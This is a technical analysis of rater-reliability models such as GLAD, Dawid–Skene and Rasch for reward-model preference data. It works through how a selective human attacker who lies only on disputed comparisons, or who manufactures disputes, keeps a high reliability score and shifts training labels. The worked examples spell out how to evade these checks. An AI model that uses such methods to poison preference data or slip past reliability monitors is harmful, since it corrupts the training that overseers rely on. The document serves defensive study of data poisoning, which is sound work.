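This model is equivalent to GLAD with α = γ and β = |Δr|, if the right answer is the response with the higher score. The log-odds of a correct vote are γΔr when that response is A and −γΔr when it is B, and since Δr is negative in the second case, both equal γ|Δr|. Even an able rater with γ = 2 is right only 55% of the time when the scores differ by 0.1 points. If the scores are equal, β is zero and there is no right answer.

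The two models also share ambiguities of scale and sign. Shejole and colleagues remove the scale ambiguity by fixing the spread of the scores.

Some models of rater reliability do not have this form. Crowd-BT, published in 2013, assumes that a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed probability and reverses it the rest of the time. A rater who follows it 90% of the time is at most 90% accurate, even on the easiest comparison, whereas in GLAD the accuracy of any rater with positive ability approaches 100% as comparisons get easier.

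GLAD and a reward model differ mainly in where the difficulty comes from. GLAD gives every item its own β, which can take any positive value, so a dataset of 40,000 comparisons has 40,000 of them, each estimated from a handful of votes. A reward model calculates Δr from the text of the responses, using the same network for every comparison. Its scores must also be consistent with each other, so if A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 0.1 more than C, then A must score 2.1 more than C. GLAD could still treat A against C as a toss-up if the few people who judged it happened to split.

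A reward model shares information between comparisons, so it can estimate raters' reliability even when no two raters judged the same item. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model together with a positive or negative trust value for each rater, using a method that does not need repeated votes. In synthetic tests where most raters were reliable, the method got the direction of the scores right about 99% of the time. The paper's larger experiments used simulated control tasks, so it is less clear how well the method would work on text.

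Content helps predict which comparisons are close. In *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. An automated judge agreed with 72.4% of their clear preferences, and agreement rose as the gap between its two scores widened. Lefort and colleagues measure difficulty by how confidently a neural network learns each label. Their measure closely matched the spread of votes on a dataset with many votes per image and remained useful on datasets with few. Han and colleagues also suggest predicting difficulty from an item's features, but did not test this. Difficulty predicted from content might also be a safeguard, because a few dishonest votes on one item would affect it less.

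But a reward model cannot identify the cause of a split any better than GLAD can. Suppose half of all raters would score the religious condolence 3 points above the secular one, and the other half 3 points below. Their pooled votes are evenly divided, so the best single estimate of Δr is zero, the same as for two nearly identical greetings. In practice, a reward model's scores may not even reflect the split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found similar score gaps on disputed comparisons and on comparisons where raters agreed, even in models trained on every individual vote. So the formulas are equivalent to GLAD's, but a trained model's |Δr| can be a poor guide to how much people disagree.

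### How often raters disagree

Experts often disagree even when they take their time. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts spent over an hour on the average comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and their agreement rate was 71.4%. They agreed most on law and regulation and least on the arts.

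Raters tend to agree less when the judgment is more personal. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), raters judged which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. They answered "about the same" 22% of the time and agreed on 65.1% of the comparisons without ties. For *AttuneBench* (2026), which covers emotional conversations, three raters agreed on 57.6% of choices on average, and one pair agreed on only 49.1%. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three raters four labels to choose from, and all three chose the same one on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from guessing.

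More specific questions get more consistent answers. Raters in *MKA* (2026) marked explicit criteria as pass or fail and agreed 99.8% of the time. The tasks were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that clearer instructions could remove some disagreement.

These averages do not show how many items are disputed. In the research report data, all three experts agreed on 57.8% of comparisons and split two to one on the rest. A toss-up produces a two-to-one split three quarters of the time, so as many as 56% of the comparisons could be toss-ups if the experts always agreed on the others. But there might be no toss-ups at all, because two-to-one splits would be just as common if 83% of experts favoured the better report in every comparison. An attacker who cheats only on disputed items would have many opportunities in the first case and very few in the second. Telling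 the two cases apart requires more votes per item, as in the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey, where at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

Published agreement rates also depend on which votes and comparisons the collectors removed. Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, calculated after removing outlying votes and the comparisons with the largest disagreements. For HelpSteer2, Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept the high-disagreement comparisons and found a κ of 0.389. They also inferred preferences from separate scores for each response, which may explain some of the difference.

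Zhang, Wang and colleagues also provide the best available breakdown of why raters disagree. They counted a comparison as divided if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one felt strongly. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of the divided comparisons and recorded the likely causes. The table omits two causes that each accounted for 5% or less. The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

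| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors are the only cause of disagreement that fits the assumption of a single hidden right answer, and they contributed to at most about a quarter of the disagreements. Even some of those disagreements may not fit, since raters can notice the same error and differ about how much it matters. Most of the other causes are differences in taste or values, or prompts that leave unclear what the user wants.

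The breakdown has two weaknesses. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, and they agreed only moderately on them. They also left out comparisons where every rater reported a tie or a slight preference, and they had no category for responses of nearly equal quality. The table therefore provides little information about close calls, which could be a large share of the disputed items in a full dataset.

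## Why errors on disputed items barely lower a rater's score

Item difficulty can conceal a selective attacker only if difficulty models penalize raters less for errors on hard items. GLAD does, and its equations give the size of the reduction.

### How one vote changes a rater's ability

Nobody knows the right answers, so in the M step GLAD treats every vote as partly correct and partly mistaken. The share that counts as correct is q, the current probability that the rater's vote was right. Writing P for P(correct), the chance of a correct vote under the GLAD formula, one vote contributes

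q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

to the total that the M step maximizes. As α increases, log P rises at the rate β(1 − P) and log(1 − P) falls at the rate βP. Weighting these rates by q and 1 − q leaves β(q − P), so for all of a rater's items together,

pull on α = sum of β(q − P).

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* gives the same result in a longer form that also covers items with more than two possible answers. q − P is how much better the rater seems to have done on an item than the model predicted. Ignoring priors, the fitted α is the value that makes the total zero.

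The table shows the pull of a single vote by a rater whose current α is 2.

| Vote | β | q | P | Pull on α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, easy item | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | +0.04 |
| Wrong, easy item | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | −1.96 |
| Wrong, disputed item, answer known | 0.1 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.055 |
| Wrong, disputed item, answer uncertain | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.01 |

When the collector knows the answers, a mistake on the easy item pulls the rater's score down about 36 times as hard as a mistake on the disputed one. Most of the gap comes from β, which is 20 times smaller on the disputed item. The rest comes from P, because a mistake is less surprising when the rater's predicted chance of being right is only 55%. This smaller penalty for mistakes on disputed items is the difficulty discount. Singer and colleagues note its counterpart, that easier items amplify the effect of a rater's expertise.

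An error on the disputed item counts even less when the collector does not know the answers. If the rater's answer still has a 45% chance of being right, the model treats it as nearly half correct. This shrinks the error's pull on the rater's score by a further factor of five or six, to about a two-hundredth of the pull of an error on the easy item.

More votes remove this uncertainty only slowly, because GLAD also multiplies each vote's weight by β when it infers the answers. Suppose ten raters with α = 2 split six to four on an item with β = 0.1. The minority answer has a 40% chance of being right. To reduce that to 10%, the other answer would need a lead of 11 votes, and preference collectors seldom get even 11 votes in total on a comparison.

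### Eighty easy items and twenty disputed ones

Suppose a rater labels 100 items, 80 of them easy (β = 2) and 20 disputed (β = 0.1). The rater gets every easy item right and deliberately gets every disputed item wrong. To give the collector the best chance, assume that the right answers and the β values are all known. The pulls balance when

80 × 2 × (1 − σ(2α)) = 20 × 0.1 × σ(0.1α),

where σ is the logistic function. The left side is the upward pull of the 80 correct votes and the right side is the downward pull of the 20 lies. The solution is α ≈ 2.48.

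An honest rater with an ability of 2 would on average get 78.6 of the easy items and 11 of the disputed ones right, which gives an estimated ability of exactly 2. So the rater who lied about every disputed item scores higher than a typical honest rater.

Some of that lead is luck, because a rater whose true ability is 2 gets all 80 easy items right only about 23% of the time. The next table separates the effect of the lies from the effect of slips on easy items.

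| Easy items right (of 80) | α if honest on disputed items (11 of 20 right) | α if lying on disputed items (0 of 20 right) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.76 | 2.48 |
| 79 | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| 78 | 1.83 | 1.71 |

The lies lower the estimate in every row, but one more mistake on an easy item would lower an honest rater's estimate more than lying about all 20 disputed items would. Changing one easy vote from right to wrong reduces the total pull by 2, because β is 2, while changing 11 disputed votes from right to wrong reduces it by only 1.1.

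For a rater who gets the average 78.6 easy items right, lying on every disputed item lowers estimated ability α from 2.00 to 1.84. With this many votes, the standard error is about 0.42, so estimates for honest raters of equal ability would often differ by more than this 0.16 drop. The 20 disputed items supply less than 1% of the statistical information about the rater's ability. If the collector does not know the answers to the disputed items and gives each lie a 45% chance of being correct, the lies lower the estimate only from 1.98 to 1.97.

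Putting a prior on ability does not change the ranking. With the prior that Whitehill and colleagues used, the attacker with the perfect record on easy items still scores higher than the typical honest rater (2.13 versus 1.87).

If the collector fitted α to the 20 disputed votes alone, with the answers known, the estimate would diverge to minus infinity, because the rater was wrong every time. But GLAD has only one α for each rater, and the easy items almost entirely determine it.

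### Models that ignore difficulty

If the Dawid–Skene method describes each rater by a single accuracy, the attacker in this example gets 80% and a typical honest rater gets about 90%. Each rater's vote is weighted by the log-odds of their accuracy, which are 1.4 for the attacker and 2.2 for the honest rater. A collector using this older model would have more reason to look closely at the attacker than a collector using GLAD would.

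But this comparison again assumes that the collector knows the answers. When the collector doesn't, the method estimates a rater's accuracy as the average q of their votes. If each of the attacker's 20 lies has a q of 0.45, they count as nine correct answers, and the attacker's estimated accuracy is 89%, compared with 90% for an honest rater with the same perfect record on easy items. Dropping β removes the difficulty discount, but in this case the uncertainty discount hides the lies almost as well.

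The Dawid–Skene method leaves fewer items in doubt than GLAD. If ten raters are all 90% accurate and split six to four, Dawid–Skene gives the majority answer a 99% chance of being right, compared with 60% in the GLAD example above. Siding often with the minority would therefore lower an attacker's score more under Dawid–Skene. It would also lower the scores of honest raters more, since some of them are nearly always in the minority on an evenly disputed item.

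The models from educational testing fall between these two, and their position depends on how difficulty enters the formula. In the Rasch model, the pull on ability is q − P, with no multiplier for the item. The table compares the pull of a mistake on an easy item (a typical rater is right 98% of the time) with that of a mistake on a disputed item (55%) when the right answers are known.

| Model | Pull of an easy mistake relative to a disputed one |
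|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene, single accuracy | 1 |
| Rasch | 1.8 |
| Three-parameter, guessing at one half, equal discrimination | 9.7 |
| GLAD | 36 |

With the same 80 correct votes and 20 wrong ones, the Rasch model would therefore estimate the attacker's ability at about 1.3 below a typical honest rater's, whereas GLAD estimates it at 0.48 above. The models use different scales, so only the direction of these differences is comparable. A collector who wants to model difficulty without overrating this attacker could choose the Rasch model, though it describes close preferences less realistically.

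The two-parameter model multiplies the pull by the item's discrimination, which could increase or reduce it. If the fitting process gives disputed items low discrimination, the attacker gets much the same protection as from a low β. Wullschleger and colleagues found discrimination harder to recover than ability when the answers were unknown, so a collector could not be sure in advance how large the discount would be. All their models also weight each possible answer by its current probability when estimating ability, so the uncertainty discount applies to every model, including Rasch.

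### Reward models with a reliability score

Errors on disputed items also count for less in some methods that estimate rater reliability while training a reward model. In the method of Hosseini and colleagues, each vote moves the rater's trust value by the prediction error times the gap between the two responses' scores. This is the GLAD update with the score gap in place of β. If a rater's trust value is 2, a lie about two responses 0.1 points apart moves it about a thirty-sixth as far as a lie about two responses 2 points apart. Training starts with every score at zero, so at first all comparisons behave like disputed ones and trust values don't move much.

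Shejole and colleagues calculate a rater's sensitivity by adding up the score gaps, counting each gap as positive if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and negative if not. They then divide the total by a weighted sum of the squared gaps. In the 80-and-20 example, the easy votes add 160 to the total. Honest votes on the disputed items would typically add 0.2, and lies on all of them subtract 2. The squared gaps are the same either way.

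Their method held up well when they added simulated spammers and adversaries to a dataset of face comparisons, even when these made up 44% of all raters. But the adversaries gave inverted or misleading answers generally, not just on faces of nearly the same age, where the small score gaps would have hidden false answers.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability while training a language model directly on preferences. They assume that each comparison has an error-free preference, which the rater either reports or reverses. A rater's reliability is the average probability that their labels match this preference. If the language model gives a label probability p and the rater's current reliability is η, the label's probability of being correct is

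w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

On an exact toss-up, p is one half and w equals η, so the vote gets a credit equal to the rater's existing reliability, whichever response they chose. A rater with a reliability of 90% gets a credit of 0.90. If the model slightly favors the response they rejected, with p = 0.45, the credit is still 0.88.

Repeating this calculation can push the attacker's estimated reliability toward 100%. Suppose the language model assigns a probability of 0.98 to each of the 80 easy votes and 0.45 to each of the 20 lies. If those probabilities stay fixed and the rater starts at 90%, the estimate rises to 97% after one round and 99% after two. A perfectly reliable rater would also choose the less likely response 45% of the time on such close comparisons, so the 20 lies, considered separately, can be explained without any rater error.

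Cao and colleagues prove that their method recovers each rater's true reliability under ideal conditions. One condition is that the model's probability differs from one half for at least one comparison the rater judged. The proof also treats reliability as a single number for each rater, so it does not apply to a rater who is reliable on easy comparisons but reverses the disputed ones.

### The case for the discount

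Collectors have good reason to accept these discounts because honest raters do not all get equally hard work. Suppose Uma and Viktor are both honest and have an ability of 2. Uma judges 80 easy items and 20 disputed ones, while Viktor judges 20 easy items and 80 disputed ones. On average, Uma is right 90% of the time and Viktor 64%.

A collector who weighted votes by accuracy alone would give Viktor's votes about a quarter as much weight as Uma's, although the two are equally able. Removing everyone below 70% accuracy would exclude Viktor but keep the attacker, who is at 80%. GLAD estimates an ability of 2 for both honest raters if each gets the expected number of items right, but its estimate for Viktor is about twice as uncertain because most of his items reveal little about his ability.

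This unfairness would be common in preference collection if collectors sent the hardest comparisons to their best raters. An expert who judged only close calls between two strong medical answers could easily have a lower agreement rate than a beginner who judged greetings.

Applying Dawid–Skene to preferences, as Huang and colleagues do, only partly protects raters who judge many ambiguous comparisons. They argue that such a rater "will not be unfairly penalized" because the method estimates reliability jointly with the answers. Uncertainty about the answers does reduce the penalty for mistakes, but it also reduces the credit for correct votes, so every disputed vote counts as roughly half right. If the disputed answers have probabilities of 45% and 55%, Viktor's estimated accuracy is about 60% and Uma's about 89%. Without a difficulty parameter, the method cannot adjust for Viktor's harder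 items.

The method also allows a third answer, the tie, which affects disputed items. It inferred a tie on 29% of MultiPref comparisons, compared with 12% when every vote had equal weight. When the method infers a tie, a vote for either response counts as an equal error, so an honest rater who picked a side loses as much reliability as an attacker who picked the opposite side. On these comparisons, the attacker gains no reliability by voting truthfully for the slightly better response, though the attacker is no safer from penalties in general.

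Apart from fairness, a collector also has a statistical reason to give little weight to votes on near toss-ups. They are such weak evidence of a rater's ability that weighting them heavily would mostly add noise to the scores.

School examiners follow the same reasoning when they choose questions. Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination*, propose scoring raters mainly on items of medium difficulty, because nearly everyone gets the easiest ones right and nearly everyone guesses on the hardest. Their model gives each rater an ability e and each item a difficulty d, both between 0 and 1. With two possible answers, the chance of a correct vote is

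d/2 + (1 − d) × eᵈ.

By this formula, a rater with e = 0.9 is 5 percentage points more accurate than one with e = 0.3 on a very easy item (d = 0.05). The gap is 20 points on a medium item (d = 0.5) and only 3 points on a very hard one (d = 0.95).

Information about a rater's ability has a similar peak in GLAD. For a rater with an ability of 2, the most informative items have a β of about 1.2, and the rater gets 92% of them right. One such item gives about 44 times as much information as an item with β = 0.1. These items are the best choice for measuring skill when a collector can give each rater only a few test items, but they are a poor choice for catching someone who answers them honestly and lies on others.

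All these arguments assume that a rater brings the same ability and intentions to every item. This is a reasonable simplification for honest raters, but it is false for a selective attacker, whose good record on easy items is no evidence of how they rate the disputed ones.

### The same discount in a simple penalty score

A collector might hope to avoid the problem by dropping models of accuracy and difficulty and looking instead for raters who disagree with everyone else. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) develops a score of this kind for finding dishonest raters, including ones who follow no particular statistical pattern. The score uses only the votes and assumes that most raters are honest.

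The soft-penalty score ignores items on which all raters agree. On every other item, each rater receives a penalty of 1 divided by the number of raters who gave the same answer, including themselves. A rater's score is the average of these penalties, and high scores are suspicious. If nine of ten raters give the same answer, each of the nine gets a penalty of 0.11 and the dissenter gets 1. If the ten raters split five to five, each gets 0.2.

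The score doesn't use β or an estimate of the right answer, but a lie on a disputed item still adds very little to a rater's penalty. Suppose the nine other raters have split five to four. An attacker who joins the smaller group makes the split five to five and gets a penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.17 for joining the larger group. Lying therefore adds at most 0.03 to the penalty for that item, whichever answer is the honest one. When the nine others all agree, a lie raises the penalty from 0 to 1.

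The 80-and-20 example gives much the same result here as with GLAD. Suppose ten raters judge every item, and the nine others split five to four on each disputed one. On 12 of the easy items, one of the nine makes a mistake, which is about the number expected from raters with an ability of 2. The table gives the average penalty for three possible tenth raters. The attacker joins the smaller group on every disputed item, which is the way of lying that brings the largest penalty, and the honest raters join it half the time.

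| Tenth rater | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Honest, no slips on easy items | 0.156 |
| Attacker, no slips on easy items | 0.167 |
| Honest, one slip on an easy item where the others agree | 0.182 |

When honest raters are evenly split on an item, either answer agrees with many of them, so a score based on agreement barely separates lies from honest answers. An honest rater who makes one mistake on a clear item can therefore look more suspicious than an attacker who lies on 20 disputed ones.

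The score is still useful against other kinds of bad rater. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that more reliable raters receive lower expected penalties when everyone is honest and each rater's accuracy is the same on every item. They also tested this score and a second one, designed for more sophisticated attackers, on five real datasets. Removing up to ten of the most suspicious raters improved the accuracy of six standard ways of combining votes by 9.8% on average.

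They define the right answer to a subjective item as the majority opinion of the population. This creates a further difficulty with preferences, because if the population is evenly divided, there is no majority for a dishonest vote to contradict.

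## The rater who cheats only on hard items

A rater loses little by making errors on disputed items, but must know the right answer to be wrong on purpose. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) builds this condition into its model. Each rater has a skill, which determines how hard an item they can solve, and a separate intention, either honest or adversarial. GLAD combines skill and intention in a single α, so it cannot represent a skilled rater who lies only some of the time.

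### Honest, wrong or guessing

Kurve and colleagues put skill and difficulty on the same scale, as in the Rasch model. A rater with skill d can solve an item of difficulty δ with probability

s = σ(a(d − δ)),

where a controls how sharply the chance falls as items get harder. Anyone who can't solve the item guesses. If they can solve it, an honest rater gives the right answer and a "simple" adversary gives a wrong one. "Crafty" adversaries have a threshold θ somewhere below their skill, and they avoid suspicion by answering honestly on items easier than that. When they can solve an item, they answer it honestly with probability t = σ(b(θ − δ)), where b controls how abruptly they switch to lying.

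The table shows the chance of a correct vote when there are two possible answers. All three raters have a skill of 4, the crafty adversary's threshold is 2, and a and b are both 2.

| Rater | Formula | Easy item (δ = 0) | Middling item (δ = 3) | Very hard item (δ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | s + (1 − s)/2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Simple adversary | (1 − s)/2 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Crafty adversary | st + (1 − s)/2 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

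So the crafty adversary is mostly right on items below the threshold, mostly wrong between the threshold and their own skill, and right half the time on anything harder. The changes are gradual, which means that a narrow gap between threshold and skill leaves little room for lying. With a threshold of 3.5 instead of 2, this adversary would be right at least 38% of the time on every item, whereas with a threshold of 2 their accuracy falls as low as 15%. (The published formula for crafty adversaries works only for two possible answers. With more than two, its probabilities don't add up to one, probably because of a misplaced factor.)

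### The middle band

A crafty adversary can reliably give wrong answers to disputed items only if those items are hard for the other raters but not for the adversary. Suppose the honest raters have a skill of 2. On the middling item, they are right 56% of the time, so their votes are almost evenly split, while the adversary with a skill of 4 is wrong 84% of the time. The number theory question is such an item for an adversary who knows some number theory.

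An attacker with the same skill as everyone else can do much less. With a skill of 2, an attacker who tries to get the middling item wrong is still right 44% of the time, only 12 percentage points less often than an honest rater.

GLAD implies the same limit. The attacker in the 80-and-20 example got all 20 disputed items wrong. A rater with an ability of 2 who tried to do this would get nine of them right on average, compared with 11 for an honest rater, and would miss all 20 about once in 150,000 attempts. The attacker in the example must therefore have known things the other raters didn't. An ordinary rater who tried the same attack would lower their estimated ability only from 2.00 to about 1.97, but would add only two errors on average.

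The middle band is probably small in preference data. It contains only items with a right answer, and errors in a response contributed to at most about a quarter of the divided comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. An attacker has no right answer to avoid when two greetings are equally good, or when two condolences appeal to people with different beliefs.

A directional attack has no such limit. A rater who wants longer responses to win only needs to see which response is longer, which is as easy on a near tie or a matter of taste as on a factual question. If honest raters would choose the longer response on half of 20 disputed items, this attacker changes ten votes, all in the same direction. If the longer response is right half the time, the attacker gets about ten items right, one fewer than an honest rater with an ability of 2. The attacker's ability estimate would barely change, even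 if the collector knew every correct answer.

The term "selective attacker" therefore has a broader meaning here than in the 2013 model. It covers anyone who is honest on easy items and dishonest on disputed ones, whether they aim for wrong answers or a particular kind of response.

### What researchers have tested

Kurve and colleagues tested only simple adversaries. In one test, computer classifiers acted as 100 raters and identified handwritten digits. Replacing a tenth of the least accurate crowd with simple adversaries raised errors per 100 items from 23.8 to 45.2 under a plain vote, but lowered them from 9.4 to 5.2 under their model. A collector who identifies simple adversaries can learn from their votes, as with inverting raters in GLAD.

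Crafty adversaries would not help in this way. The tested fitting procedure classifies each rater as either "honest" or "simple adversary". A rater who got 80 easy items right and 20 harder ones wrong would look more like an honest rater with only moderate skill, because a simple adversary would have got the easy items wrong too.

They left tests of crafty adversaries to future work. The abstract of the journal version by Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2015), *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Variable Task Difficulty, Worker Skill, and Worker Intention*, mentions malicious raters in general but no test of crafty ones. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Attack under Disguise* that malicious raters who disguised their behaviour kept high estimated reliability under the older Dawid–Skene method on three real datasets, though they assumed the attacker knew all the honest votes.

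### Can an attacker tell which items are disputed?

A hired rater normally sees the prompt and the two responses but not other raters' votes, so an attacker who wants to cheat only on disputed items has to predict from the text where honest raters will disagree.

Models can predict disagreement from text to some extent. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict how widely people's ratings of a comment would vary from its text alone. Their best models' predictions had rank correlations with the actual variance of 0.31 for toxicity, 0.39 for offensiveness and 0.45 for hate speech. These correlations may understate how predictable disagreement is, because the variance of four or five ratings is a noisy measure of how much people in general would disagree. The hate speech items had about 11 ratings each, which could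 be one reason for their higher correlation.

The models did worse on comments that split people into two opposed camps. Zhang and Çöltekin measured this split with an index that is 1 when half the raters choose the low end of the scale and half the high end, and 0 when no raters oppose each other. The models often underestimated the index. This suggests that an attacker would find disputes over values harder to spot than comments that merely produce a spread of opinions.

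The evidence on preferences between chatbot responses is thinner. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked language models to predict how people had voted on five datasets, including HelpSteer2. Asking a model what share of people would give a certain answer worked better than asking it ten times for people's most likely answer and counting the replies.

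On the items that divided people most, reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers predicted disagreement better than ordinary chat models in only 18% of matched tests. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions in most tests. Giving the models five worked examples usually made them worse on HelpSteer2, though it helped on hate speech. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and larger ones generally did better, so current models may predict disagreement more accurately.

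Simple cues are of limited use. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of a text as predictors of disagreement, including its length and how much hedging it contained. Only length had a statistically significant association with human disagreement, with longer texts dividing people more. An attacker might also expect disagreement when two equally good models wrote the responses, but Jha found no such pattern in MultiPref. The expert and crowd majorities differed on 48.1% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51.4% of those between widely separated ones. (This measure is broader than choosing opposite winners.)

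Reward models can learn something about disagreement if they predict a range of scores instead of one. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), such a model predicted several separate peaks more often when human ratings of a response were more divided. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists four public preference datasets that are suitable for training because they have several judgments per comparison. Ordinary scores are less informative. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that scores from reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well on the items people disagreed about most.

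Collectors have more information for predicting disagreement than a lone attacker does. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes models that combine an item's text with information about each rater, such as demographics or past votes, to predict who will disagree. A rater rarely has that information about the rest of the pool. But not everything a collector can record helps predict disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked what people read while they compared responses and found no association between reading less of a response and disagreeing more.

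A human attacker can also rely on their own sense of how close a comparison is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in HelpSteer3, the stronger some raters' preferences were, the more often another rater, whose vote was held out, agreed with them. Someone who finds two responses hard to separate can therefore reasonably expect other people to find them hard too.

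But the test included only comparisons on which all the remaining raters preferred the same response, so it does not cover comparisons on which groups of people disagree. With the condolences, for example, a religious rater and a secular one might each find the choice easy, and neither could tell from their own certainty that the other disagreed.

### How good does the prediction have to be?

A correlation of 0.4 between predicted and actual disagreement is not enough for an attacker who relies on the predictions alone. Suppose a fifth of all items are disputed and the attacker lies on the fifth that a model rates most likely to be disputed. If predicted and actual disagreement both follow bell curves, about 38% of the lies will be on disputed items, compared with 20% for an attacker who picks items at random.

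In the 80-and-20 example, that would mean about eight lies on disputed items and 12 on easy ones. Under GLAD, if the collector knows the answers, one lie on an easy item counts against the attacker as much as 20 lies on disputed ones. The attacker's estimated ability would fall from 2 to about 0.8, which a collector could easily notice.

This calculation probably underestimates the attacker's chances. It treats every item as either very easy or nearly a toss-up, but many of the wrongly chosen items would be somewhere in between, where a lie lowers the attacker's score less. An attacker can also read the responses and vote honestly whenever one of them is plainly bad. To keep a good score, the attacker only has to avoid the easy items, not find every disputed one or identify them precisely. Most competent raters can probably do that, though none of these studies tested it by asking people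 to predict other people's votes.

### Making an easy item look hard

An attacker may not need to find disputed items, because GLAD estimates difficulty from votes that include the attacker's own. Suppose five honest raters agree on an item, up to three other raters dissent, and every ability is fixed at 2. The table shows the best-fitting β, first with no prior on β and then with the prior Whitehill and colleagues used. The pull on α is the effect of each dissenting vote on that rater's estimated ability.

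| Votes | β, no prior | Pull on α, no prior | β, with prior | Pull on α, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Infinite | – | 2.95 | – |
| 5–1 | 0.80 | −0.67 | 1.10 | −1.00 |
| 5–2 | 0.35 | −0.19 | 0.78 | −0.63 |
| 5–3 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.40 |

Without a prior, three dissenters can make an item on which every honest rater agrees look like a toss-up. The probability that the honest answer is right falls from 99.8% with one dissenter to 89% with two and 50% with three. The penalty also disappears, because GLAD then treats all eight votes as guesses.

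If all raters have the same ability and there is no prior, β is zero whenever the square of the winning margin is no greater than the number of votes. A 5–3 vote has a margin of 2, whose square is less than 8, so β is zero. Eight coin tosses would often produce a margin of that size, so under GLAD the votes are not evidence that anyone could tell the responses apart.

By the same rule, one dissenter is enough when an item has three votes, since a 2–1 split has a margin of 1, and two are enough when it has five. Preference collectors seldom get more than five votes per item, so one attacker acting alone could make some items look difficult. With eight votes, it would take three raters working together or one person with three accounts.

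The prior makes this attack much less effective. It gives very low values of β little probability, so the 5–3 item gets a β of 0.59 instead of 0, and the honest answer still has a 91% chance of being right. Each dissenter also receives a penalty of 0.40, more than seven times the penalty for a known error on an item with β = 0.1. On a 2–1 item, the prior raises β to about 0.85, and the lone dissenter's penalty is 0.58. A prior that allows more hard items would suit preference data, which has many close calls, but it would weaken this protection.

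These penalties add up over many items. Suppose a rater's votes on 80 easy items give an estimated ability of 2. If the rater then helps to create five 5–3 splits, and the item estimates stay at the values in the table, the rater's estimated ability falls to about 1.75. With 20 such splits, it falls to about 1.36. The model then gives the dissenters' votes less weight, so the honest answers become more probable and the items seem easier. Both changes increase the penalty in the next round of fitting.

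Even without a prior, too many created disputes make bad raters a better explanation than hard items. If a 5–3 item is a toss-up, the probability of those eight votes is 1 in 256. If the item is easy and the three dissenters are guessing, it is 1 in 16. Each created dispute therefore favours guessing over a hard item by a factor of 16. Honest votes are evidence against guessing. Each time the three dissenters all get an item with β = 2 right, an ability of 2 is favoured over guessing by a factor of about 7.6. A long record of honest work can outweigh a few created disputes, but as the share of created disputes grows, the best-fitting abilities of the dissenters fall.

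## What corrupting only disputed comparisons changes

An attacker who lies only on disputed comparisons can keep a high estimated ability, but the attack works only if the lies affect the result. Honest raters already split almost evenly on a disputed item, so a few dishonest votes might do no harm. The effect depends on how the collector turns votes into labels and on whether the lies all favour the same thing.

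### From votes to labels

Once GLAD has estimated the raters' abilities, an item's difficulty can't change its hard label, but dishonest votes can. Suppose nine honest raters, each with ability 2, split five to four for A on an item with β = 0.1. The log-odds that A is right are 0.2, a probability of 0.55. Three attackers with the same estimated ability then vote for B. B now leads seven to five, the log-odds fall to −0.4, and the probability of A falls to 0.40. The hard label changes from A to B, even though GLAD has correctly identified the item as a near toss-up.

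Training on hard labels ignores how narrow the win was. With soft labels, the false votes move the target for A only from 0.55 to 0.40, which pushes the reward model about a seventh as hard as reversing a hard label. Dropping disputed items removes the false votes along with the honest ones.

An attacker has more influence when each comparison gets fewer votes. In the usual case of one vote per comparison, the attacker's vote is the label. With more votes and a majority rule, B wins a toss-up 50% of the time if everyone is honest. If one voter is an attacker who wants B to win, B wins 75% of the time with three votes and 69% with five.

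### Replacing one coin flip with another

If honest raters choose between two friendly greetings at random, reversing every vote would still leave the split at about half and half.

Undirected lies about near ties weaken any slight preference honest raters have, but don't create a new one. If 55% of honest raters prefer A, and a tenth of all votes come from attackers who reverse their honest choice, A's share falls to 54%. The gap between the two fitted scores shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16 points, and A still comes out ahead.

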